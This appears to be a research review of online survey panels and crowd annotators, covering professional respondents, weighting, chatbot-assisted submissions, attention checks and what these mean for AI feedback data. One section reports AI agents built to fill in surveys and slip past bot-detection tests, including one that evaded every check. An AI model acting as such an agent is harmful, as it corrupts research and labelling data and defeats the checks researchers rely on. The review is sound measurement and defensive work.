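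The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI (AI with feelings or experiences) was 57% on Prolific and 66% in the Ipsos sample. The report also combines questions into six scores. The last column below gives each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the report's test statistics and sample sizes, so that scores on different scales can be compared.

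| Score | Ipsos average | Prolific average | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| Belief that AI has a mind | 45.61 | 40.62 | 0.22 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.17 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.17 |
| Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 |
| Support for treating sentient AI well | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 |

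By the usual conventions, one gap is moderate and the others are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means a randomly chosen person from the Ipsos sample would show more moral concern than a randomly chosen Prolific participant about 62% of the time. With a gap of 0.14, the figure would be 54%. The samples differed much more in their experience with AI. In the Prolific sample, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

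Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative, but its members came from commercial panels, including Dynata, Disqo and Ipsos's own iSay. It was more carefully balanced than the other sample, with quotas for education and income as well as age, sex, race and region, but it was not drawn at random from the population. Both samples therefore consist of people who take surveys online, and comparing them can't establish which is closer to the public.

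*Chain of Alignment* (2024), a project on aligning language models with public opinion, recruited Prolific participants to match US adults on gender, age and party. These participants were still more optimistic about AI than the random sample of Americans Pew had surveyed in 2023.

### Why matching on demographics isn't enough

Researchers usually try to correct an unrepresentative sample by matching it to the census, either with quotas during recruitment or with weights afterwards. Weights make the answers of underrepresented groups count for more. Matching works if the people who join a panel think like those of the same age, sex and education who don't join, but it can fail completely if attitudes affect who joins.

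Suppose a population includes 1,000 women in their forties with degrees, half of them keen on AI and half wary of it. If 2% of the keen women and 1% of the wary ones join a panel, it will have ten keen women and five wary ones from this group. Two-thirds of them will be keen, compared with half in the population. A pollster can weight these 15 women's answers so that the group has its proper share of the sample, but two-thirds of the group will still be keen.

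*Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a case of attitudes shaping willingness to join a panel. Researchers asked people whether they would take part in a panel that mixed human and AI respondents. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI, scoring 3.63 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who said they probably wouldn't. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have removed the gap. However, people who say they would join a panel don't always do so.

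Legleye and colleagues tested matching directly by weighting the French panel members to resemble the whole sample on age, sex, education, standard of living, household and size of town. Before weighting, 22% of the panel members expressed political views online, compared with 12% of all internet users. Weighting lowered the panel members' figure only to 21%, so matching removed almost none of the difference.

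Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between their Prolific and Ipsos samples came from differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern and 7.6% of the gap in caution about sentient AI. On the other four measures, the Prolific sample scored lower than the Ipsos sample, although its make-up predicted higher scores. Adjusting for these characteristics would therefore have widened those gaps.

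Weighting may also fail to correct the relationships between answers. Brüggen, van den Brakel and Krosnick (2016), in *Establishing the accuracy of online panels for survey research*, compared opt-in samples from the Dutch panels with random samples. The opt-in samples gave less accurate percentages and noticeably different relationships between variables, and weighting did not remove the differences.

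A sample can match the demographics of the population it is drawn from and still contain too many experienced participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares 2,500 people who took a survey on Prolific with the platform's active participants in the US, Britain and Canada. The two groups differed only modestly on most demographic characteristics, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in the survey in all three countries. Quotas for age and sex would not have fixed that, and most researchers set no quota for experience.

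### Why people may undercount their own surveys

Some panels limit how often members can take part, so a heavy participant has a reason to underreport how many surveys they take. Because of this, Hillygus and colleagues reran their analysis without the people who claimed to have taken no other surveys in four weeks, assuming this was the least honest answer. The results became stronger in almost every case.

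Even honest people have trouble remembering how many surveys they take. Someone who takes several a day can only guess at a monthly total, and may not know whether to count a questionnaire that screened them out after two minutes. Panel memberships are not much easier to count. In Gittelman and Trimarchi's study, 23% of respondents said they belonged to no panel, though all of them had come through an online sample source. Some may have arrived through an advertisement without joining anything, but others had probably forgotten or preferred not to say.

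Panel members can also overstate how many surveys they take. Hillygus and colleagues cite a study in which 14% of panel members claimed to own a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter that fewer than one person in 1,000 owned. People who make such false claims might also give unreliable survey counts.

If heavy participants claim to be light ones, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Suppose that 40% of 100 heavy participants prefer short chatbot answers, and 60% of 200 light participants do. If half the heavy participants say they take few surveys, the group recorded as light grows to 250 people, of whom 140, or 56%, prefer short answers. The measured gap between the groups is then 16 points instead of 20.

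That assumes the people who hide their activity otherwise resemble the heavy participants who admit it. If they are also careless, their bad answers are counted in the light group, which makes professionals look better than they are. Some of the novices who did badly in the surveys Zhang and colleagues analysed may have been experienced participants who hid their activity. Only a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports, such as a record of the websites people visit, could identify them.

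## Donated browsing and chatbot records

People who can't remember how many surveys they take may still have a record of them in their browser. Some researchers therefore ask participants to donate their web or chatbot histories, then match these to survey answers or platform records. *Who's cheating on your survey?* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) used web-tracking data from Germany and the US to catch people cheating on political knowledge questions. A browser history covers every panel a person visits, unlike one company's logs. But people have to agree to share it, and those who agree may be unusual.

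### Survey visits in web histories

In *Survey Professionalism*, Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 96 million web visits by 3,886 Americans who took part in surveys in 2018 and 2019. The participants came from Facebook advertisements, the Lucid marketplace and YouGov's panel. Those from Facebook and Lucid uploaded up to 90 days of desktop browsing history, while the YouGov members had installed tracking software that also covered phones.

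The researchers counted a web address as a survey site if it belonged to a known questionnaire provider or contained the word "survey". Research assistants also checked the 500 most visited addresses in each sample by hand. The definition also covered sites where people sign up for surveys, choose them or collect rewards. Each page opened counts as one visit, so a single questionnaire can produce many visits. MTurk was among the largest survey sites in the data, so some of these visits may have been for other paid tasks, including data labelling.

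In their main comparisons, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues called people professionals if they averaged more than 100 survey visits per day online. They also tried two other definitions, in which surveys made up more than half of a person's web visits or more than half of their browsing time. The table gives the lowest and highest shares that the three definitions produced.

| | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
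|---|---|---|---|
| People | 707 | 957 | 2,222 |
| Survey sites as a share of all web visits | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Professionals, lowest estimate | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.7% |
| Professionals, highest estimate | 10.9% | 11.6% | 66.2% |

The Lucid participants visited survey sites about nine times as often as they visited Google. Yet survey visits were least concentrated on Lucid, where heavy survey taking was common, and most concentrated in the Facebook sample, where a few people made most of the visits. A low share of visits from the most active participants can therefore mean that nearly everyone on a panel takes many surveys.

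All these shares depend on the assumption that professionals are no more likely to donate their data than other people with similar demographics. That may be wrong, because someone who takes surveys for money may also be more willing to sell a browsing history. Lucid donors could earn up to $25, and only 15.8% of the people who started the survey donated. If professionals were twice as likely as others to donate, a donor sample with 34.7% professionals would come from a population with about 21%. When Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues relaxed the assumption, their lowest estimates fell to about 20% for Lucid, just under 5% for YouGov and 1.1% for Facebook.

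### Professionals' opinions and answers

The professionals had no consistent political or demographic profile. On Lucid, they were older and more conservative than other participants under every definition of a professional. They were also more educated and more likely to be white, but not under every definition. In the YouGov sample, the professionals felt warmer towards the opposing party under every definition. They also knew less about politics and followed it less, much as Hillygus and colleagues had found in their 2010 YouGov sample. But on Lucid, the professionals were more interested in politics than other participants.

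The comparison may have missed real differences. The Facebook sample had between a dozen and about 80 professionals, depending on the definition, too few to detect any but large differences. The comparison also covered only standard demographic and political questions, not preferences among chatbot answers.

The median professional finished the survey faster than the median non-professional in all three samples, by 6.9% (86 seconds) on Lucid, 13.4% on Facebook and 18.7% on YouGov. The evidence that professionals were more likely to straightline, or give the same answer to every item in a set, was weaker. The researchers used sets of statements in which some items were worded in the opposite direction, so that straightlining was contradictory. Professionals did this more often in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only for YouGov, and only under the main definition.

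Asking people the same question twice is a better test of careless answering, because someone who clicks at random will tend to change their answers. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues compared answers across two rounds of each survey, using 59 questions for Facebook, 149 for Lucid and 31 for YouGov. Professionals were less consistent than other respondents on some questions and more consistent on others, and the average difference was close to zero. Two experiments within the Lucid survey had the same effects on professionals as on everyone else.

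This eases concerns about attention, but the same consistency could be a problem in AI feedback. Random answers partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a reward model can learn a consistent preference. If very active annotators are as consistent as these survey takers, any unusual tastes they have are more likely to end up in the model.

### Taking the same questionnaire twice

Web histories can also reveal when one person enters the same study more than once, which the study's own records may miss. Eleven common questionnaire providers give each questionnaire its own web address. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues counted a repeated attempt when someone returned to the same address at least an hour later, after visiting other pages.

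By this measure, 71.5% of Lucid participants had tried to retake at least one questionnaire, compared with 26.7% of the Facebook sample and 15.3% of the YouGov sample. On average, Lucid participants had tried to retake more than eight questionnaires. Counting only attempts at least 24 hours apart lowered the Lucid figure only to 68.2%. The YouGov figure covers questionnaires on other companies' sites, because YouGov runs its surveys on its own system.

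| Tried to repeat at least one questionnaire | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 74.4% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Non-professionals | 21.1% | 8.2% | 44.6% |

Someone who opens hundreds of questionnaires has more chances to repeat one, so professionals would repeat more questionnaires even if everyone behaved alike. But they also repeated a larger proportion of the questionnaires they opened.

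People can return to a survey without trying to get paid twice. Someone on two panels may receive the same survey through both, and a diary study might use the same link every day. The researchers could see only that people had returned, and some may have been blocked from taking the survey again. Still, they regard the repeated attempts as arguably their most worrying finding. People over 65, Republicans and people from non-white groups were all somewhat more likely to make them. Researchers often struggle to recruit these groups, so a quota meant to improve a sample's balance could let the same person in twice.

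An AI developer that recruits through a marketplace could have the same problem. If one person joins a labelling project through two panels, the dataset will list them as two annotators, and a per-account limit on comparisons will let them complete twice the intended number.

### ChatGPT histories matched to Prolific submissions

The browsing data predate chatbots that can fill in a survey. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, covers December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers already had ChatGPT histories from 767 Prolific participants who used the chatbot at least weekly. In the summer of 2026 they asked these participants for their Prolific records and obtained usable ones from 408, covering 712,930 submissions.

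Both records are timestamped, so the team could find every submission during which the person had sent ChatGPT a message. There were 12,564, or 1.76% of the total. Many of the messages had nothing to do with the study, so the team used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in each exchange. The model detected such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total. Its classifications matched those of the paper's lead author for 88% of a random sample of 100 overlapping submissions.

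The Gini coefficient for all submissions was 0.575, lower than the minimum of about 0.67 implied by TurkPrime's grouped figures for MTurk. But the comparison is rough. Everyone in the Prolific group had completed more than ten studies before joining, which leaves out the least active people and probably lowers the coefficient. The team also counted only submissions made between a person's first and last recorded ChatGPT messages, so someone with three years of chat history could contribute far more than an equally busy person with three months. This would raise the coefficient.

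AI-assisted submissions were much more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.856. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, made 64% of them. Without those 21, the rate of assistance would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%.

Still, about 68% of the 408 had used ChatGPT at least once, though only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. People reported much less use when Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants who had not been selected for AI use. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others saw two lists of statements and reported only how many in each were true of them. A random half saw the AI statement in one list and the rest saw it in the other, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate without revealing any individual's answer. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answer.

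In a follow-up, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If those people behaved like the 408 donors, about 43% of all participants would have used it on a study at least once, roughly three times the larger survey estimate. Some survey respondents probably forgot or hid their use. But the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and one classifier error was enough to count a donor as a user. The 1% figure is less sensitive to such errors than the 68% figure.

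### Are the most active people to blame?

Sehgal and colleagues found no association between how many submissions a person made per day and the chance that a given submission involved ChatGPT. Suppose one worker makes 2,000 submissions, another makes 200, and both use ChatGPT on 1% of them. The busier worker produces 20 assisted submissions and the other produces two. Excluding the busier worker would also discard 1,980 unassisted submissions and leave the rate at 1%.

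The 21 people behind most of the assistance were fairly active. The published rates imply that they made about 12% of all submissions, well over twice their share of the group. Ranking people by their number of assisted submissions tends to pick out busy people anyway. But 12% is still far below their 64% share of assisted submissions, because they used ChatGPT on about 5.5% of their submissions, compared with 0.4% for everyone else.

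General ChatGPT use predicted AI assistance better than activity on Prolific did. Each standard-deviation increase in a person's daily ChatGPT use was associated with roughly twice the odds of assistance on a given submission. Assistance was also more likely on longer and better-paid studies. The analysis adjusted for ChatGPT use when it tested the effect of submission volume, so it compared busy and occasional workers with similar ChatGPT use. Because so much of the assistance came from 21 people, it could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, these results give little support for treating a high submission count as a sign of AI use.

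Payment checks did not identify these workers either. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. For 60 of the assisted submissions, the study's instructions visibly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

About 53% of assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or another answer of a fixed type, the form most AI comparisons take. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not cover these, because it screens only open-ended questions. More than half of assisted submissions included help with a personal, attitudinal or evaluative response. An annotator who asks ChatGPT which of two responses is better may submit the chatbot's preference as their own, and the judgments of annotators who do this are not independent of one another.

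### Higher estimates from single tasks

Other researchers have reported far more AI use than 1%, usually from a single task that involved writing. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in three studies. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which is consistent with help from AI or another source. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is closer to an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

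Surveys that ask whether someone has ever used AI measure something different. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants. About a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions, but fewer than 10% used it very frequently. Forty percent of the participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. In *Hybrid Panels*, 73% of respondents reported no AI use in their work on Prolific, and the rest said they used it for minor language revisions.

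These results can all be true. Someone who uses ChatGPT on one study in a hundred is among the third who have ever used it, but completes 99% of their submissions without it. The task also matters, because a chatbot saves more effort on a written summary than on a row of rating scales. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, places text-heavy tasks at the highest risk. AI labelling includes both kinds of work, and annotators who write model answers have more reason to use a chatbot than those who pick the better of two responses. A single rate of chatbot use for all annotation would therefore be misleading.

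The platform can affect data quality more than the task does. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted outside text back in, pasted text for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so the usual entry requirement had not screened out those who were flagged.

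The MTurk figure has no independent check, and some people may have reported AI use because they were clicking at random. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some accounts may have belonged to the same person or group. Suspected AI use was lower in another MTurk survey that blocked copy and paste, but 29% of responses were poor in other ways, such as answering "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

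### AI agents and the dispute over them

Someone who takes a few answers from a chatbot still has to sit through the study, but an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a browser, can complete the whole survey. Rilla and colleagues point out that someone could run agents in several studies at once. This could concentrate influence further, because time otherwise limits how many studies one person can complete.

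In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gave coherent answers and evaded standard checks. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) then reported suspiciously machine-like reaction times among 39 Prolific participants in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accepted another researcher's argument that their markers were not enough to show that bots were present. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the group's original letter with an audit of one platform based on typing speed and pasting, which they presented as evidence that contamination was "real and substantial".

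Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this work mixes up three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a panel account without human involvement. Maintaining an account is much harder, because a panel company can check its identity, devices and behaviour over time. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his code and that the audit lacked the details needed to judge it. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected their reply.

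Both of those researchers also worked on the largest attempt to count agents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and no more than 1% elsewhere, and most of the suspects resembled old-fashioned scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could test the detector, which was much the same complaint his critics had made about his agent.

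Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), an academic team with its own tests, have since supported parts of both positions in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their survey to 211 people in person to see how often real humans failed the tests, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective. On the same five tests, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint and 41% on MTurk. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. People who pasted in answers could also fail, so these are rates of suspected rather than confirmed agent use.

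Westwood was right that an agent can pass the detection tests. An expert who knew the tests fully built one that escaped detection every time. But it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes compared with 8.2 for a human. That would keep most people from running such agents for profit, at least until they become cheaper. On Prolific, the evidence favours Rothschild and colleagues' view that agents are still rare.

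Suspected AI responses can also change a survey's findings. Participants who failed the tests rated using AI on surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did. Their answers raised the MTurk average well above the in-person group's. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues removed those answers, the difference was no longer significant.

### Who shares their records

The people in both donation studies had agreed to unusually intrusive requests. Sehgal and colleagues' 408 donors came from 2,884 people who had met the conditions for the original ChatGPT study, so about one in seven reached the final analysis. At the last step, those who shared their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't, and the invitation had not mentioned their chat histories. No similar check exists for the earlier step, when most eligible people did not complete the original study and donate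 their chats. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT for paid work had a reason to drop out at that earlier step.

The 1% figure also leaves out other chatbots, such as Claude and Gemini. About three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, but the researchers did not collect those histories. This omission lowers the estimate, while selecting weekly ChatGPT users raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

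Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues' data are more than seven years old, and Lucid's participant pool may have changed a great deal since they were collected. The data from the Facebook and Lucid samples also leave out anything people did on their phones. The findings on professionals' opinions and consistency date from a period when a fast, coherent answer almost certainly came from a human.

Sehgal and colleagues studied only Prolific, which had the lowest failure rate of the seven platforms that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested. The large gap between Prolific and MTurk is a good reason not to apply the 1% figure to annotation data from other platforms.

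## Tests of attention and prior exposure

Platform logs and browsing histories record how much people do, so researchers use other methods to test how well they do it. They put trick questions in surveys, repeat well-known experiments on people who may have seen them before, and follow workers through months of the same task. When experienced participants perform differently from others in these tests, there are three possible explanations.

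Practice may have changed how experienced survey takers respond. Someone who has answered hundreds of questionnaires may read instructions more closely than a beginner, or may have learned how little reading is needed. Alternatively, practice may change nothing, and the people who stay on a platform for years may have been unusual from the start. Screening may also have removed careless people before they could build up a long record.

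To isolate the effect of practice, researchers need to test the same people more than once instead of comparing veterans with beginners. They can find out whether people who stay were different from the start by comparing their first attempts with those of people who soon left. They can measure the effect of screening by letting people who fail a check continue, or by varying the pass mark at random.

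### Trick questions

A common attention check asks people which sports they play, but a sentence buried in the instructions tells them to ignore the question and type "I read the instructions" instead. In late 2013, two psychologists gave this check to 396 MTurk workers and 85 undergraduates, who all took it online and unsupervised. Of the workers, 95% passed, compared with 39% of the students.

The workers might have recognised a well-known trick. The psychologists therefore wrote a new question about personality traits, which 96% of 185 workers and 26% of 245 students passed. But the new question still looked like an attention check, with a long block of text and a box to type in. In a third study, a short introduction to some demographic questions told people to tick the first two answers to the next question, which were two obscure political parties. Only 25.5% of 149 workers and 2.2%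 of 90 students passed.

Three-quarters of the workers failed the attention check that didn't look like one, so part of their earlier success may have come from practice at spotting such checks. But that check was harder for everyone, and workers still did far better than students. Practice at spotting checks also can't explain the results of the third study, which asked how much people would pay for a can of soda from a shop described as either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. The description affected workers' answers much more than students', accounting for about 11% of the relevant variation among workers and 1% among students, so the workers were reading more closely. However, all of them had approval ratings of at least 95% and had completed at least 100 tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether their carefulness came from practice or screening.

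The psychologists also warned that people who learn to look for traps may read innocent questions with suspicion. An annotator with this habit might catch an error that ordinary users would miss, but might also mark down a chatbot's response for a detail that few users would care about.

### Attention on different platforms

*Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) compared 474 MTurk workers with 782 people from Prime Panels, a service that recruits from many commercial survey panels. Everyone began with four vocabulary questions, such as which word is most related to "moody". Of the MTurk workers, 94.1% answered all four correctly, compared with 68.3% of the panel members.

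Prime Panels normally turns away people who fail a vocabulary test, but the researchers let them continue, so the effect of screening can be measured. Among panel members who passed the test, 78% also passed all four attention checks later in the survey, compared with 45% of those who failed it. Screening therefore raised the panel's pass rate from about 68% to 78%, still below the 90% among MTurk workers who had passed the same test. Those workers had also met the usual approval and experience requirements to enter. Leib Litman, one of the authors, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to Prime Panels and had an interest in showing that screening works.

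MTurk did much worse a year later. In September 2020 Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, recruited about 500 Americans from each of five sources without quality filters. On Prolific, 69% passed both attention checks, compared with about 46% on MTurk and 22% on each of the commercial panels Qualtrics and Dynata. When the researchers tried again in March 2021 with the usual approval and experience requirements, MTurk workers averaged 4.55 out of 7 on a combined score for attention, comprehension and honesty. The average was 5.87 for Prolific participants and 5.78 for MTurk workers vetted by CloudResearch. Three of the five authors worked for Prolific, but academics with no such tie have since found the same large gap between the two platforms.

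Peer and colleagues also asked how many hours a week people spent on the site. In the first study, MTurk workers who reported longer hours gave better data, while those on Prolific who reported longer hours gave worse data. In the second study, the Prolific result disappeared, and on MTurk longer hours were linked to better data only among people who called the site their main source of income. The worst data came from MTurk workers who said they depended on the site for income but spent little time there. The researchers suspect that these people rush through studies to earn as much as possible. Another possible explanation is that careless respondents also answered the questions about hours and income without reading them.

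Attention checks would not catch an annotator who reads carefully but lies about their qualifications. In the 2021 study, the vetted MTurk workers passed more attention checks than the Prolific participants did. Yet 55% of the MTurk workers claimed to qualify for a well-paid future study whose age range excluded them, compared with 48% on Prolific.

By 2024 even a long record on MTurk did little to ensure reliable answers. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the two answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated in samples of 100 people each from Prolific and from Connect, CloudResearch's own platform, but on MTurk more than 96% were positively correlated. Requiring more than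 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% did not fix this in a sample of 600, and neither did removing people who failed common attention checks.

Part of the reason may be that the person using an account is not always the one who earned its record. In a 2026 paper, Litman and several co-authors investigated MTurk accounts with a history of bad data, which other researchers had blamed on bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they showed the people using these accounts pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English. Of the problematic respondents, 96% chose the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the accounts were run by real people, often with limited English, and the team found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs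 for sale. Litman's company sells tools for keeping such people out, but a market in accounts would explain why experience requirements stopped working, and a high task count in an old MTurk dataset may therefore not describe the person who did the labelling.

### Meeting the same experiment twice

Prior exposure can affect careful participants too. In 2015 Jesse Chandler, Gabriele Paolacci and others published a study in which people completed the same 12 experimental tasks twice, from a few days to a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, and shrank most among people who switched to the other version of a task. Someone who has seen both versions can work out what the experimenter is comparing. Because the same people took part both times, the study is good evidence that exposure itself changes responses.

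On MTurk such exposure was common. In the 2019 comparison, Chandler and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they had seen it before.

| Had seen the task before | MTurk | Prime Panels (passed vocabulary test) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test (three puzzles with tempting wrong answers) | 78.7% | 19.1% |
| Trolley problem | 61.2% | 11.0% |
| Choice between two responses to a disease outbreak | 25.3% | 6.9% |
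| Guessing the height of Mount Everest | 5.6% | 6.6% |

MTurk workers scored about as well on the reasoning puzzles as students at top universities. People who had seen the puzzles before did much better than people who hadn't, so the scores reflected memory as well as reasoning.

The trolley problem is closer to the sort of judgment annotators make, because it has no agreed answer. Participants say whether they would sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Among panel members who passed the vocabulary test, 89% would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, and 31% would push someone into its path, a gap of 58 points. The gap was 48 points among all MTurk workers and 51 among those who had not seen the problem before. The difference between this last group and the panel was no longer statistically significant, but the group had only 173 people, so the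 test could have missed a real difference. Prior exposure had no detectable effect on the disease question.

These comparisons rely on people's memories of what they have seen. Unlike the 2015 study, they also compare different people, so those who had seen the trolley problem before may have had different moral views to begin with.

Experience with experiments might also affect how people treat each other. In 2014 David Rand and colleagues pooled 15 of their own experiments, covering 6,910 decisions about whether to cooperate with strangers for money. People who had to decide quickly cooperated more on average, but the effect varied, partly with their experience of such experiments. Rand and colleagues argued that people bring cooperative habits from daily life, and that experience of anonymous one-off games can weaken those habits. The effect of time pressure is disputed. When 21 laboratories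 repeated one of the team's earlier experiments, it did not increase cooperation overall.

### Years in an Austrian election panel

Political scientists worry that repeated interviews change the people being interviewed, an effect called panel conditioning. Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner (2025), in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, looked for this effect among Austrian voters who were interviewed up to 23 times. Participants came from a commercial opt-in panel, earned two euros per interview and completed about six interviews on average.

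In the last round, the researchers compared roughly 2,800 people who had done different numbers of interviews, adjusting for demographics and politics. Each extra interview was associated with a 0.3 percentage point lower chance of failing an attention check. If that rate held throughout, someone on their 23rd interview would be about seven points less likely to fail than someone on their first. The number of interviews had no significant relationship with "don't know" answers, straightlining, extreme opinions, speeding, time taken or how diligent people said they had been.

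Partheymüller and colleagues suggest that experienced members had become familiar with attention checks. The design can't rule out that careful people were more likely to stay, because it compares different people at one time. The researchers also had no fresh sample drawn separately at each round for comparison. The number of interviews is a poor measure of total survey-taking too, because someone new to the election study might have been answering the same company's other questionnaires every day for years.

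In the study, people over 40 completed two to three more interviews than people in their thirties, and university graduates completed about one more than people with vocational training. People with a migration background completed about one fewer. Political interest and position on the left-right scale made no significant difference, so long-serving members of this panel were no more likely to have strong or unusual politics.

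### Image annotators over several months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) is the closest test of long-term AI labelling. It analysed three jobs that MTurk workers did for Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated images. In the largest, 2,674 people wrote more than five million short descriptions of parts of images over nine months. In another, workers wrote questions and answers about images, and in the third they checked questions and answers written by others.

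The most active 20% of workers did 91.8% of the description tasks, 90.9% of the question-writing tasks and 88.9% of the checking tasks. On the description job, the top 1%, roughly 27 people, did 24% of the work. They completed an average of 5,455 tasks each, equivalent to about 45 eight-hour days.

Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, quality hardly changed.

| | At the start | At the end |
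|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy of questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with the majority when checking | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Seconds per item checked | 4.5 | under 3.4 |

These figures come from the same workers over time, so they are better evidence about practice than any comparison of veterans with beginners. Practice made people about 25% faster without changing their accuracy. This is a problem for quality checks based on speed, because a developer who discarded the fastest annotators could be discarding the most practised ones. Rettig and Blom (2024), who studied attention in a probability panel, concluded that response times alone would misclassify fast readers as inattentive.

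Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing just enough to get paid. They gave 1,134 people a checking job with known answers mixed in, and randomly set the accuracy needed for payment at 70% or 96%. They also randomly chose who could see their own score. Average accuracy was 93% to 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The strict standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 stopped working after falling below it.

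In this experiment, a stricter standard removed people without making anyone more careful. Differences between workers also appeared early. Among people who eventually wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Both results suggest that experienced annotators are careful mainly because careful people stay, although workers may have learned quickly during the first five tasks.

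As workers gained experience, their writing became more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases that were unique within a pair of consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of the people writing descriptions came to rely on stock sentences that were true of almost any image. Those sentences would pass an accuracy check even though they would repeat the same few habits thousands of times in the dataset.

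Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by asking other workers to vote on each answer. This is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether zebras have stripes, but a vote cannot establish which of two good chatbot responses someone ought to prefer. The researchers did not study preferences, and they caution that their results may not extend to more complex work.

### Attentive samples and missing views

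Removing careless people improves the data, but it can exclude some groups more than others. The 2019 comparison of MTurk with Prime Panels allows a rough check of this. The first column below combines the published figures for people who passed and failed the vocabulary test. The last column is from the American National Election Studies, which drew its sample at random.

| | Prime Panels, everyone | Prime Panels, after screening | MTurk | National sample |
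|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 23% | 26% | 4% | 33% |
| No college degree | 51% | 48% | 35% | 73% |
| Black | 9% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Liberal | 33% | 31% | 56% | 36% |

Screening made the panel less representative of the country on race and education, but more representative on age. A vocabulary test might well exclude people with less schooling or weaker English who would have answered honestly. But the true losses are probably smaller than the table suggests, because people who click at random also misreport their demographics. Among those who failed the test, 22% claimed to have answered the Mount Everest question before, compared with 7% of those who passed.

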